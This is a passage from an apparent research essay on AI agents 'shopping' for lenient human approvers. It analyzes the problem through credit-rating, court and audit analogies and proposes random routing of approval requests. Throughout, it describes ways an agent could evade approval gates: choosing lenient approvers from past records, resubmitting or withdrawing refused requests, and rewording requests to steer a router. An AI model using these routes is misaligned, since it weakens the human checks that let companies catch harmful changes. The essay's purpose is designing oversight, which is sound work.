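*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models whether an agent asks for approval at all. The agent chooses whether to act on its own or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. If the agent asks, the human's choice determines what happens, which may include correcting the action or shutting the system down. Both choose repeatedly as the situation changes, and each tries to maximize its own long-run reward.

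Overman and Bayati give two conditions under which the agent can safely pursue its own reward, meaning that it can't benefit from acting more independently in a way that leaves the human worse off. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks what either player gains by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. The human's rewards must also satisfy an assumption about their structure.

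The guarantee covers an agent that switches from asking to acting alone. Its model has only one human, so it doesn't cover an agent that switches from asking A to asking E, and that switch can fail the same test. An agent that scores only for finished tasks gains 55 points on average by sending a harmful change to E instead of A, while the company's chance of suffering the harm rises by 55 percentage points. Extending the guarantee would require showing that an agent never benefits from switching approvers when the switch leaves the company worse off. Subtracting the full harm of an approved change from the agent's score would achieve this for changes the agent knows to be harmful, but that again depends on tracing the harm.

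### A direct experiment

Researchers could use existing methods to test how an agent chooses an approver. The agent would work in a simulated company where some actions need approval and two people can give it. Both would have the same job title and authority and answer after the same delay. The agent could find their earlier decisions in ordinary project records. The researchers would randomly assign a lenient record to one name and a strict record to the other. They would also vary which name appears first, so that a model's tendency to pick the first name on a list isn't mistaken for a preference for leniency.

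The two approvers' records should show equal competence, so that an agent that chooses the lenient approver can't be choosing the better judge. For example, the strict approver might have approved 84 percent of acceptable requests and 16 percent of unacceptable ones, and the lenient approver 98 percent and 50 percent. In signal detection theory, which measures competence separately from leniency, these figures represent the same ability to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, with different thresholds for approval.

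Each task would have an acceptable and an unacceptable version that differed in one fact, as in the work by Fayyazi and colleagues. The main measure would be the share of first requests sent to the lenient approver. An indifferent agent would send that approver half of each kind. An agent that sent 70 percent of both kinds would be favoring easy approval in general. If it sent 50 percent of the acceptable requests and 70 percent of the unacceptable ones, it would be using the lenient approver where a refusal was most likely, which would be more worrying. Researchers could see who received each request from its address, without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

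Detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent with 80 percent reliability would take about 390 independent runs of each kind. Repeating a few tasks many times would not provide enough independent runs, because an agent tends to behave similarly each time it is given the same task.

Further versions could separate the causes. If the preference disappeared when the researchers removed the old records, the agent had probably been using them to plan. If the agent chose whichever approver answered faster, convenience would be the better explanation. Researchers with access to training could compare agents rewarded only for finished tasks with agents also rewarded for making a justified request that an approver refuses. Making the strict approver the known expert on the code would show whether an agent gives up expertise to get approval more easily.

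In a final version, the first approver would always refuse, and the researchers would record whether the agent revised its proposal, stopped, or sent the same request to the other person. Going to the other person could correct a mistaken refusal if the change was acceptable, so the comparison with unacceptable changes matters here too. The researchers could also replace the simulated approvers with real people, whose records would be much harder for an agent to read.

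## Where the comparison with credit ratings, courts and review boards fails

No study has recorded which of several equally authorized approvers an agent picks, so the case for worrying about approver shopping rests partly on analogy with people. Bond issuers, litigants and medical researchers can sometimes choose who reviews them, and economists, legal scholars and regulators have studied how they use that choice. But an agent doesn't pay its approver and has no reputation to lose, so some of those findings may not apply to agents.

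### Three kinds of applicant

A company that sells bonds usually has a credit rating agency grade the risk that it will not repay them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) write in *The Credit Ratings Game* that the company typically pays the agency only if the rating is published, so it can look at a proposed rating, turn it down and go to a competitor. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) quote a former manager at the rating agency Moody's who could refuse only one questionable deal during his tenure. The banker on that deal brought in another agency and got the two top ratings he wanted.

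In the United States, a plaintiff can often file the same lawsuit in any of several courts, and lawyers call picking the most favorable one forum shopping. *Why Do Judges Compete for Cases?* (Gugliuzza and Anderson, 2025) reports that in 2015 plaintiffs filed over 2,500 patent cases in the Eastern District of Texas, nearly half of the national total. A single judge in Marshall, a town of 23,000 people, heard the vast majority of them. A Supreme Court decision in 2017 reduced filings there, but by 2021 a judge in Waco, also in Texas, was receiving nearly a thousand patent cases a year. Waco had received fewer than ten a year before his appointment in 2018.

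Patent owners who sued in the Eastern District in 2008 and 2009 won 45 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent nationally. The gap may partly reflect which cases they took there. Gugliuzza and Anderson think favorable verdicts matter less than procedure, because most patent cases settle and plaintiffs want rules that put pressure on the other side. An agent could also have more than one reason for choosing an approver, since one who asks no questions is attractive even if she is no more lenient than anyone else in her final decisions.

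Medical researchers need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects the people taking part in a study. In 1998 the inspector general of the US health department wrote that his office had "heard of a few situations" in which researchers or sponsors unhappy with one board had switched to another without telling it about the first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials, said in *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) that it was considering requiring disclosure of earlier reviews, and asked the public how often such switching happened. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) reports that it received 55 comments, and that most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of the practice and did not consider it a significant problem. The federal office that oversees research on human subjects also had no reason to believe it happened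 with any regularity. FDA concluded that the practice was absent or too minor to justify a rule, and dropped the idea.

The comments are weaker evidence than they appear, because a board would not know first-hand about an earlier refusal unless someone told it. Still, the agency had openly asked for examples and received few. Applicants may be able to choose their reviewer, and have a reason to exploit that choice, without the practice becoming common. A company that lets its agent choose among five engineers has created an opportunity for approver shopping, but would still have to find out whether the agent uses it.

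### Honest errors and lowered standards

An applicant who chooses the reviewer can gain through selection or catering. In selection, the applicant picks among reviewers whose standards stay the same. In catering, reviewers lower their standards to attract or keep applicants.

Selection doesn't require any reviewer to be lenient. In a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp, which Bolton and colleagues summarize, rating agencies report honestly, but noisy information gives issuers more opportunity to shop. Suppose two agencies estimate the quality of a bond with independent, bell-shaped errors that average zero, and the issuer publishes the higher estimate. On average, the published rating then exceeds the truth by

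0.56 s

where s is the standard deviation of each agency's errors. If that is half a grade for an ordinary bond, the bias is a little over a quarter of a grade. If it is two grades for a complicated product, the bias exceeds a full grade, though both agencies are honest and equally strict. Investors who understand this can discount the rating, but naive investors overpay.

The same thing can happen at the online shop. Suppose each of the five engineers approved 25 percent of harmful changes, and they erred independently. An agent that asked until someone agreed would get 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent, of harmful changes approved, close to the 81 percent it gets when the engineers' individual approval rates for harmful changes range from 5 to 60 percent. So a company can't prevent this kind of approver shopping just by training its approvers to the same average standard.

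Bolton and colleagues add catering to the picture. An agency in their model posts a fee, privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad, and proposes a rating, which the issuer may buy or refuse. Half of all investments are bad, and some of those default. An agency that rated a defaulting investment highly suffers a loss of reputation. An issuer has no reason to buy a bad rating, so an agency that sees a bad signal earns its fee only by inflating. It gains by doing so if

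F > q d L

where F is the fee, q is the probability that the agency's signal is right, d is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and L is the reputational loss. With q at 80 percent and d at 50 percent, inflating pays once the fee exceeds 40 percent of the loss. In a boom, when d might be 10 percent, a fee worth 8 percent of the loss is enough. The fee can also be higher in a boom, because more investors take ratings at face value and an issuer gains more from a good one.

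In the model, competition from a second agency makes the market less efficient under a broad range of assumptions, because the issuer's ability to pick the more favorable rating outweighs the extra information investors could get from a second opinion. The shop faces the same trade-off when it adds approvers but lets the agent choose among them.

Griffin and colleagues tried to find out which mechanism was at work before the 2008 financial crisis. They studied 2,790 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds that banks cut into slices with different claims on the repayments. Slices with two AAA ratings, the highest grade, defaulted more often than slices with one, even though investors had paid extra for them. If agencies had kept to their standards and issuers had published only good ratings, the slices with two should have been safer, because a slice with one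 might have failed another agency's test.

That result counts against pure selection, but it doesn't fully fit catering either. If the second rating were worthless, the two groups should have done about equally well, so the deals probably differed in some other way too. Better evidence comes from 716 deals for which Griffin and colleagues obtained the assumptions of both Moody's and its rival S&P. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30.3 percent on average, yet nearly all the AAA slices that both agencies rated carried the same grade. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice ten percent larger than S&P's did, S&P raised its own figure by about seven percent. When S&P's model allowed the larger slice, Moody's raised its figure by 3.5 percent.

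Larger adjustments predicted later downgrades, whereas the adjusted deals should have done well if the agencies had been acting on information their models left out. Griffin and colleagues conclude that the agencies were catering, though they call their regressions only an approximation of how the agencies interacted. Other research they cite is mixed. In one study of asset-backed securities, those with a single rating were downgraded more often, as one would expect from selection. Griffin and colleagues also point out that catering depends on shopping, since an agency feels pressure to match a lenient rival only because issuers can leave.

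### Agents do not pay approvers

An engineer at the shop gets the same salary whether she approves a request or refuses it. Bolton and colleagues examined a reform that would put rating agencies in nearly the same position. New York's attorney general and the three main agencies had agreed that issuers would pay for a rating in advance, whatever it turned out to be. In their model, paying in advance removes the agencies' incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers still shop for favorable ratings unless they also have to disclose every rating they requested.

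In the shop, the main motive for catering therefore disappears, but selection remains. An agent can raise its chance of getting a harmful change approved from 25 to 60 percent without any of the five engineers lowering her standards. Bolton and colleagues also warn that, under the reform, agencies with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy. An engineer on a fixed salary likewise earns nothing extra by reading closely.

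Reviewers can cater to the people who choose them even when they receive no fees. Federal district judges have fixed salaries and jobs for life, so extra cases bring them more work but no more pay. Yet Klerman and Reilly argue in *Forum Selling* (2016) that judges in the Eastern District of Texas tried to attract patent owners by changing their practices on case assignment, the exchange of evidence and rulings without trial in the owners' favor. They suggest that the judges wanted prestige and business for the local economy. Gugliuzza and Anderson list seven motives, including interest in the subject, fame, beliefs about what the law should be, extra resources for the court, and a career after leaving it.

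Several of these could apply to an engineer. Engineer E's trust in the automated tests already reflects a belief about how review should work. Another engineer may enjoy being known as the person who gets releases out, or may hope it leads to a promotion. The requests may also come from a project that the engineer's own team needs. But while the Texas judges wanted more cases, few engineers want more interruptions. An engineer who wants fewer can refuse some borderline changes and let the agent ask someone else. So if the agent chooses whom to ask, careful engineers may get fewer requests, and the company will get less of their judgment.

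The main problem therefore seems more likely to be engineers catering to their employer than to the agent. The condition F > qdL still applies if F stands for whatever an engineer gains by saying yes, such as avoiding a fifteen-minute explanation or pleasing a manager who wants the release out. If she is 80 percent sure that a change is harmful, and the company traces one harmful change in five back to its approver, her expected loss from approving it is 16 percent of what she would lose if the company blamed her. A manager who rates engineers by how quickly they clear requests can easily make her gain from saying yes larger than that, without asking anyone to approve something harmful.

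Pressure on approvers needs a different remedy from selection among them. Suppose pressure for speed moves each of the other four engineers halfway toward E's leniency. A would then approve 32.5 percent of harmful changes instead of 5, and the average for the pool would rise from 25 to 42.5 percent. An agent that always went to E would still get 60 percent approved, so the agent would gain less by choosing and the company would gain less by taking away the choice. If the pressure made everyone as lenient as E, it wouldn't matter who picked the approver or whether the pick was random. The company would have to stop rewarding speed, or give as much credit for a justified refusal as for an approval.

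Payment would matter again if a company bought its approvals from an outside firm. Klerman and Reilly describe a close parallel in disputes over internet domain names, where the trademark owner alone chooses which private firm will decide the case. They doubt that this produces unbiased decisions. A firm that supplied human approvers to companies with agents, and lost customers when its staff refused too often, would have the same incentives as a rating agency, even though the customer and not the agent paid the bill.

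A company could check for catering roughly as Griffin and colleagues did, by looking at whether reviewers shift their standards toward those of a more lenient colleague. If engineer A becomes more lenient after the agent starts taking A's requests to E, A may be responding to the competition. If A's standards stay the same while the requests move, the company is seeing selection rather than catering. Approval rates alone could mislead the company, because the agent may keep sending A the easy requests and take only the doubtful ones to E. The company would need to give both engineers the same planted requests before and after the agent starts going to E.

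### Whose reputation restrains whom

There is also little evidence that reputation holds human applicants back, as people assume when they say that an agent can shop freely because it has no reputation to protect. The reputation in Bolton and colleagues' model belongs to the rating agency, which reviews the bonds. Litigants face little stigma for choosing a favorable court. Gugliuzza and Anderson quote a judge who called the practice "a national legal pastime", and they note that a lawyer who fails to do it may be committing malpractice. Reputation may matter more to medical researchers, who work in small professional communities. This could help explain why FDA heard of so few cases, but the time and paperwork of a second application could explain it equally well.

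Concern for reputation still restrains the reviewer when the applicant is an agent. At the shop, the approver is a person whose name is in the log, and she can lose standing if she approves something that breaks the checkout page. As with a rating agency, how much this restrains her depends on whether failures happen and whether anyone traces them to her. After a year without an outage, the risk of blame will seem remote, and she may grow more lenient, as the agencies did in a boom. If four other engineers could have approved the same change, she may also feel less responsible for it. The company can strengthen this restraint by reviewing a sample of past approvals and telling each engineer how hers turned out.

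On the applicant's side, the reputations of the company that deployed the agent and the company that developed the model are the obvious substitutes for the agent's own. The deployer has a strong reason to care because it suffers the harm, but it can act only if it notices the problem, and approver shopping leaves a log full of valid approvals. The developer learns even less about individual approvals inside its customers' systems. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, many users could see the fault in their own conversations. If a model favored lenient approvers at a thousand companies, each company would see only a small part of the evidence. Developers' reputations may therefore deter obvious failures better than a slow weakening of review.

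A company could instead give each agent a lasting identity, a record of its requests, and permissions that the company can revoke. In the earlier scoring example, where a finished task is worth 100 points, an agent that can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones gains 13.6 points on average by asking E instead of A. An agent that knows its change is harmful gains 55. If the company detects one case of shopping in ten, the lost permissions would have to be worth more than 136 points (about 1.4 finished tasks) to outweigh the first gain, and more than 550 points (5.5 tasks) to outweigh the second. A busy agent suspended for a day could lose more than that.

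This works only if the prospect of losing permissions changes the agent's behavior. If training scored each task separately, a later loss of permissions never lowered a task's score, so no suspension, however severe, will deter the agent. The company can describe the penalty in the agent's instructions, but Wei and colleagues found that written policies restrain some models much more than others. The developer could also retrain the model on records of lost permissions. If neither approach changes the agent's behavior, revocation still protects the company because a suspended agent can't ask anyone for approval. But the company also loses the agent's useful work, and it has to catch the problem before it can suspend the agent.

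The record also has to belong to something that is hard to replace. If an administrator can create a new agent account in a minute, they can discard a bad record just as quickly. Suspending one copy of a model does little if twenty others have the same weights and instructions. An update can also make an old record a poor guide to the new version. It would make more sense to tie the record to the combination of model version, instructions and tools, and to suspend every copy that shares them.

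A good record can create risk. Bolton and colleagues summarize a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency builds a reputation through accurate ratings and later exploits it by selling inflated ones. An agent would need to plan across tasks to do this deliberately. But if a company relaxes its checks after a hundred good requests, the next bad one is easier to approve, whether or not the agent planned it.

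### Differences that the comparison tends to miss

A lawsuit needs lawyers, and a second ethics application can take weeks, but an agent can ask again by sending one more message. The expense or delay of applying deters harmful requests more than harmless ones, because harmful ones are less likely to be approved. If an agent earned 100 points for a finished task and lost 30 for each request, it would gain from requesting approval for a change it knew was harmful only if it asked E. It would still gain from taking a harmless change to any of the five engineers. If it lost only one point per request, the loss would no longer deter it from taking the harmful change to the other engineers.

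The company shouldn't respond by penalizing every request for approval. An applicant who finds court too expensive can only go without a ruling, but a badly contained agent may be able to act without asking. If the company wants to penalize requests, it should penalize only those repeated after a refusal.

Reviewers' reputations also matter less at an approval gate. Bolton and colleagues cite work by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole on sellers who choose among certifiers with different standards, such as academic journals. If nobody learns about a rejection, a seller may try the strictest certifier first, because buyers value its approval most. The software at a gate treats every valid approval alike. Approval from A lets the shop's agent install the same change as approval from E, so the agent has no reason to try A first. A company could give it a reason by letting a stricter engineer's approval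 cover more, for example a series of related changes instead of one. The company would have to limit this to engineers who are also competent, or it would reward needless refusals.

Investors who distrust a rating agency can demand a higher return, which limits how much an inflated rating is worth. An approval gate doesn't discount approvals from lenient approvers. Bolton and colleagues trace much of the damage in their model to trusting investors, and in that respect an approval gate resembles a market where all investors are trusting.

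Issuers and plaintiffs are separate organizations with their own histories, while many of a company's agents may be copies of one model. Copies that read the same records will tend to pick the same approver. The Eastern District of Texas rose from outside the top ten districts for patent lawsuits in 2003 to first by 2007, according to Klerman and Reilly. Twenty copies of an agent at the shop could all start asking the same engineer on their first morning, and they would tire that engineer out. An update to the model could also change the preferences of all its copies on the same day, at every company that uses it.

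This concentration is easy to see, however. If 20 copies each made five requests in a day and chose at random among five engineers, each engineer would receive about 20 requests, with a standard deviation of four. An engineer who received 40 would be five standard deviations above that, so anyone reading that day's log could tell that the choices weren't random, but not whether the cause was her leniency, her expertise or her position at the top of an alphabetical list.

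Most human institutions also struggle to see what applicants asked for and didn't get. Bolton and colleagues quote a president of Moody's who said that the market did not know which agencies had looked at a deal without winning the job. Commenters on FDA's proposal worried about the work of passing information between review boards, especially for studies with many sites, and about delays while boards waited for it. At the shop, every formal request goes through the same gate, so recording refusals takes almost no work and delays nobody. But a log of requests doesn't show choices the agent made before asking. An agent that reads old pull requests and goes straight to E leaves no refusal to record, and neither does one that sounds out an engineer in a private chat. Bolton and colleagues note a similar limit in credit ratings, where compulsory disclosure reveals only explicit shopping.

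A company can also take the choice away from its agent, because it owns the approval system and its engineers can delete the field where the agent enters a name. Removing the choice is much harder in markets and courts, where many independent bodies have to agree. The body that sets policy for the US federal courts has supported assigning cases at random since 1995, according to U.S. Courts. But when it issued new guidance against judge shopping in March 2024, the Northern District of Texas declined to change its practice, as Common Dreams reported.

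The company is also better placed than the agent to choose the approver. Klerman and Reilly argue that competition between courts does harm when the plaintiff alone chooses the court, but can do good when both sides agree on one in their contract. When they sign, neither knows who will sue whom, so both want a court that is accurate and cheap. A company that assigns approvers before it knows which changes will be harmful is in a similar position, since it gains from sound changes and bears the losses from bad ones. A manager with a deadline tomorrow is not in that position and shouldn't pick the approver.

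Klerman and Reilly also consider the argument that forum shopping could correct courts that lean too far toward defendants. Similarly, an agent at the shop might avoid A because A refuses so many harmless changes, and sometimes the agent would be right. But its choices make approval more likely whether the approvers as a group are too strict or already too lenient, and a company that finds A too strict can talk to A.

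| Lesson from human institutions | What happens to it with agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants gain by choosing even if every reviewer is honest | Carries over | Approvers need only disagree |
| Fixed pay for reviewers ends inflation for fees but leaves shopping | Carries over | Approvers already have fixed pay |
| More reviewers give the applicant more to choose from | Carries over | A larger pool helps an agent that picks its approver |
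| A few reviewers can attract most of the requests | Carries over and happens faster | Copies of one model may make the same choice |
| Reviewers lower their standards to win applicants | Weakens | The agent pays nothing, though an employer may reward fast approval |
| Reviewers fear for their reputation | Weakens if nobody traces harm to the approver | The log names her, but four colleagues could have approved the same change |
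| Applicants fear for their reputation | Weakens, and was weak for litigants | A penalty deters only an agent whose behavior responds to it |
| The cost of applying limits further attempts | Reverses | Another request is nearly free |
| Applicants may try the strictest reviewer first | Reverses | Every valid approval opens the gate equally |
| Outsiders rarely learn of refusals | Reverses for formal requests | One system can record them all |
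| Nobody can easily take the choice away | Reverses | The company controls the gate and the approver pool |

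## Assigning approvers at random

The online shop can use random routing, where a router instead of the agent picks an eligible approver for each request, using a random draw that the agent can neither influence nor repeat. A harmful change then has a 25 percent chance of approval, the average of the five engineers' rates, instead of the 60 percent it has when the agent always asks engineer E. This works without any engineer becoming stricter, but it depends on the details of the procedure, especially on what happens when the first approver doesn't say yes.

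### The procedure

1. The approval gate saves the exact action the agent proposes, along with the description the approver will see.
2. The router lists the people who have authority over this kind of action, know enough to judge it and have no stake in it.
3. It removes anyone who has already received a full day's share of requests.
4. It draws one of the remaining people, using random numbers that the agent can't see or generate again.
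5. It ties that person's answer to the saved request, so that a yes permits that action and no other.
6. It records who was eligible, whom it removed and why, whom it drew, and when.

If the gate skips the first step, the agent may learn who will review the request and rewrite it to suit that person. It could also change the action after approval. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system that guards against changes after approval. When an action needs approval, the system stores the tool's name, its parameters and the risk assessment, then resumes from the stored copy once the action is approved.

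Italy's system for auditing town budgets is a practical model for the second and third steps. Since December 2012, local offices of the interior ministry have used a computer to draw the auditors at random (Vannutelli 2022, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*). A town of under 5,000 people can get an accountant with two years' experience, but a town of over 15,000 gets someone with ten years' experience and at least two earlier municipal appointments. Local officials and recent council members can't audit their own town, and nobody can hold more than eight appointments at once. Without similar rules, the shop's router might send a database change to someone who has never worked on the database, or to the engineer who told the agent to make the change.

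The shop should count the requests each engineer has received that day, rather than those still open. A careful engineer takes longer over each request, so more of them are open at once. If the router removed engineers who had many open requests, it would keep removing the strictest. Without A and B, the average chance of approving a harmful change rises from 25 to 37 percent.

If the router calculates the approver from the text of the request by a fixed formula, the choice looks random, but an agent that knew the formula could alter the text until the formula picked E. This would take about five versions on average. Drawing a fresh random number after the gate has saved the request prevents this.

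For the fifth step, Joshi recommends giving each request its own identifier and refusing any answer whose identifier is unknown or already used. Some programs keep only one "current request", so they can apply a person's answer to a request that the person never saw.

The record lets the company check that the draw was fair and compare the engineers' approval rates. Because requests are assigned at random, all five engineers see a similar mix, so a lasting gap in their approval rates reflects differences between the engineers rather than their requests. If one request in ten is harmful, the company would need data on about 85 requests to each of A and E to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between their approval rates.

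### Second draws

Random routing is weakest if an agent can resubmit a refused request and reach a different engineer. A harmful change then has a 45 percent chance of approval within two attempts. With unlimited attempts, an agent gets 81 percent of harmful changes approved, the same as without a router.

Letting the agent withdraw requests causes a similar problem if it can see whom the router drew. Suppose the agent may withdraw a request once, before anyone answers, and have the router draw again from all five engineers. If it knows how lenient each engineer is, it can keep a request that goes to D or E and withdraw one that goes to anyone else, which raises its chance of approval from 25 to 33 percent. With unlimited withdrawals, it can keep withdrawing until the router draws E, which raises its chance to 60 percent. Hiding the engineer's name until the answer arrives removes this advantage,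 but the agent could still withdraw a request that has gone unanswered for a suspiciously long time.

A better rule is to keep each request with the same approver. If the agent withdraws a request or lets it expire, and then sends it again, it goes back to the same engineer. A revised version should too, since that engineer can tell whether the revision meets the objection. The company can make exceptions for illness or leave, provided that a person or the staff calendar decides when they apply. A refusal should also be binding, so that no other approver of the same rank can override it without new facts or an appeal.

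The router then has to recognize a repeated request, and matching the exact text isn't enough because the agent can change a word. For a similar problem with shell commands, Joshi suggests reading a command strictly when deciding whether to allow it and loosely when deciding whether to refuse it. Likewise, the shop could make each approval cover only the exact saved action, but count any request that touches the same files for the same task as a repeat. The loose test will sometimes send an unrelated change to an engineer who has already seen something like it, which does little harm.

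The assignment also has to survive a restart. Joshi notes that a program that shuts down with a request open may record a cancellation that the model later treats as a refusal. If the router also loses its assignments, restarting the agent triggers a new random choice of approver.

### When nobody answers

Passing unanswered requests to someone else shifts decisions toward the people who meet deadlines, who may differ from those who miss them. Suppose the engineers who read more carefully also take longer, so that A answers within the time limit for 20 percent of requests, B for 40, C for 60, D for 80 and E for all of them. If every unanswered request goes back into a draw among all five, E decides a third of the requests and A decides one in fifteen. Harmful changes then get through 34 percent of the time, even though each draw was fair and the agent did not influence it.

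The company could instead wait for the first person drawn, treat silence as a refusal, or escalate to a backup approver it has named in advance. With the same response rates, the results are:

| What happens to an unanswered request | Harmful changes approved | Harmless changes approved | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It waits for the person drawn | 25% | 95% | 3.8 |
| The gate denies it | 20% | 58% | 2.9 |
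| The router draws again from all five | 34% | 96% | 2.9 |
| It goes to a backup as strict as B | 24% | 94% | 3.9 |
| It goes to a backup as lenient as E | 44% | 97% | 2.2 |

Denial lets the fewest harmful changes through, but it also stops 42 percent of the harmless ones. An approval is no stronger evidence than it is under repeated draws, because in both cases the answers come mostly from the quick engineers. If the agent can resubmit a denied request and get a new draw, denial amounts to repeated drawing.

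Waiting for the chosen approver keeps the draw fair but takes time. Joshi reports a waiting rule for five agent programs, four of which wait indefinitely. A reminder after a set delay helps and leaves the decision to the approver. The delay also matters less if the agent has other work. In Pan and Hou's system, the agent receives a reference number for the pending request and continues with other tasks until the answer comes.

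Escalation suits urgent requests, but the table shows how much depends on the backup reviewer. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises companies to escalate to a secondary reviewer or fall back to a safe default if the first reviewer is unavailable. It doesn't discuss how strict the secondary reviewer should be. For changes to the agents themselves, such as a new prompt or tool, AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* allows automatic approval on timeout when the risk is low and suggests a backup approver when it is higher. A company that follows this advice should choose a backup at least as careful as its average engineer and check how many requests reach the backup.

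In Italy, a computer draws three names for every vacancy, and the town has to offer the post to them in the order drawn. Vannutelli reports that about 20 percent of first-drawn candidates declined, mostly because they lived too far away, and that under 3 percent of towns needed a new draw. Refusals were unrelated to a town's finances. The shop would want to run a similar check by comparing unanswered requests with answered ones.

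### Requiring two approvals

A company can also require two approvals for its riskiest actions. If the router draws two different engineers and they judge independently, both approve a harmful change 5.3 percent of the time and a harmless one 89 percent of the time.

| Rule | Harmful changes approved | Harmless changes approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer, drawn at random | 25% | 95% | 3.8 |
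| Two engineers, both picked by the agent | 18% | 96% | 5.3 |
| One picked by the agent, one drawn from the other four | 10% | 93% | 9.5 |
| Two engineers, both drawn at random | 5.3% | 89% | 17 |
| Two approvals needed, but the agent may replace anyone who refuses | 36% | almost 100% | 2.8 |

The agent's best choice is D and E, who together approve 18 percent of harmful changes. So a second approval helps even when the agent picks both people, and by these figures it helps slightly more than drawing a single engineer at random. But if the agent can keep replacing whoever refuses, it needs only two willing engineers out of five, and it finds them for 36 percent of harmful changes. Requiring two approvals is then a weaker safeguard than requiring one from a randomly drawn engineer whom the agent can't replace.

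The engineers will often miss the same things. In the earlier example, where half the harmful changes are blatant and half are well hidden, two randomly chosen engineers both approve 0.5 percent of the blatant ones and 15 percent of the hidden ones, or 7.7 percent overall. The two should answer without seeing each other's decision, because an engineer who knows that a colleague has approved a change has less reason to read it closely.

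Requiring two approvals takes nearly twice as much of the engineers' time. If the agent makes 100 requests a day, each engineer gets 40 instead of 20, and under Turan's model of tiring approvers, their reliability would fall to 70 percent by the last request. The rule also rejects 95 of every 900 harmless changes, up from 49. It makes sense for deleting customer data but probably not for correcting a help page.

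### The Gujarat experiment

The best-known trial of random assignment concerns pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories have to commission a yearly environmental audit, and until the reform each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They put about half the factories, chosen at random, under new rules:

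- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that other factories reported paying.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7 percent of factories over the limit for airborne particles, while the independent engineers found 59 percent over it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of particle readings just below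 the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from random assignment. Each factory got either the whole package or none of it, and Duflo and colleagues say the sample was too small to test the parts separately. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, since repeat measurements do little if a factory can still hire an auditor known for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Two comparisons, neither of them randomized, provide some separate evidence for two of the parts. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution levels auditors reported at factories under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. More tentatively, the risk of a repeat measurement also seems to have mattered, because auditors at factories under the old rules reported more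 accurately after a recent repeat measurement.

Some audit firms in the Gujarat experiment worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often for factories under the new rules. The reform therefore worked largely by reducing catering. The shop's engineers have fixed salaries and don't depend on the agent for work, so random routing would help there mainly by changing who reviews a request. The experiment is a poor guide to the size of that effect.

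Gujarat's regulator kept the idea and in 2015 introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong. Neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can decide who audits which factory. A company should likewise keep its managers from overriding the random assignment, since a manager with a deadline may want the request to go to E as much as the agent does.

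### Town auditors, judges and rating agencies

Italy's reform is closer to a test of assignment alone, because it left the rules on auditors' pay unchanged. Towns switched to the random draw as their existing auditors' terms ended, so Vannutelli could compare towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched. Those that switched early increased their budget surplus by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mostly by collecting more property tax. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to less than 1 percent.

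Even this reform changed more than who picked the auditor. It also brought in almost 14,000 new auditors and ended the chance of reappointment, which had given auditors a reason to please the mayor. The effect was larger in towns whose last chosen auditor could still have hoped for a second term, which again suggests that auditors had been catering to mayors. Barone, Conti and colleagues, in *Auditors' conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse, including their budget surpluses. Stricter auditors might have caused this by making towns report honestly, but that would make the improvement Vannutelli found harder to explain. Both studies found that the draw had an effect, but in opposite directions on the measure they share.

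Random assignment doesn't help if the applicant can choose the pool. Courts may assign cases to judges at random, but a plaintiff who can file in a place like Marshall or Waco, where one judge heard nearly all the patent cases, can still in effect choose the judge. The same could happen at the shop if each team had its own approvers and the agent decided which team a change belonged to. The router should determine the team from the files the change affects.

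After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress considered stopping bond issuers from choosing their own rating agencies. Senator Al Franken proposed a public body that would pick the agency for each new structured product, such as a bundle of mortgages. The resulting law, as printed in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to set up an assignment system that prevents issuers from selecting the agency. It also lets the Commission adopt a better alternative if it finds one.

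The SEC's staff had to study the idea first. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) notes that the commission expressed no view on the findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the report compared an assignment system with changes to an existing SEC program and with other ways of paying agencies, then recommended a public discussion. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) interpreted this as a sign of doubt. The SEC held the discussion in May 2013, nearly three years after the law passed. The shop's task is much easier because it can change its own software without anyone's consent.

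### What current tools offer

Code-review software already takes some of the choice away from requesters, mostly to spread the work. GitHub has two methods for choosing reviewers when a request is addressed to a team, and both use fixed rules rather than chance. The round-robin method picks whoever has gone longest without a request. The load-balancing method aims to give everyone the same number of reviews in any 30-day period, taking unfinished reviews into account.

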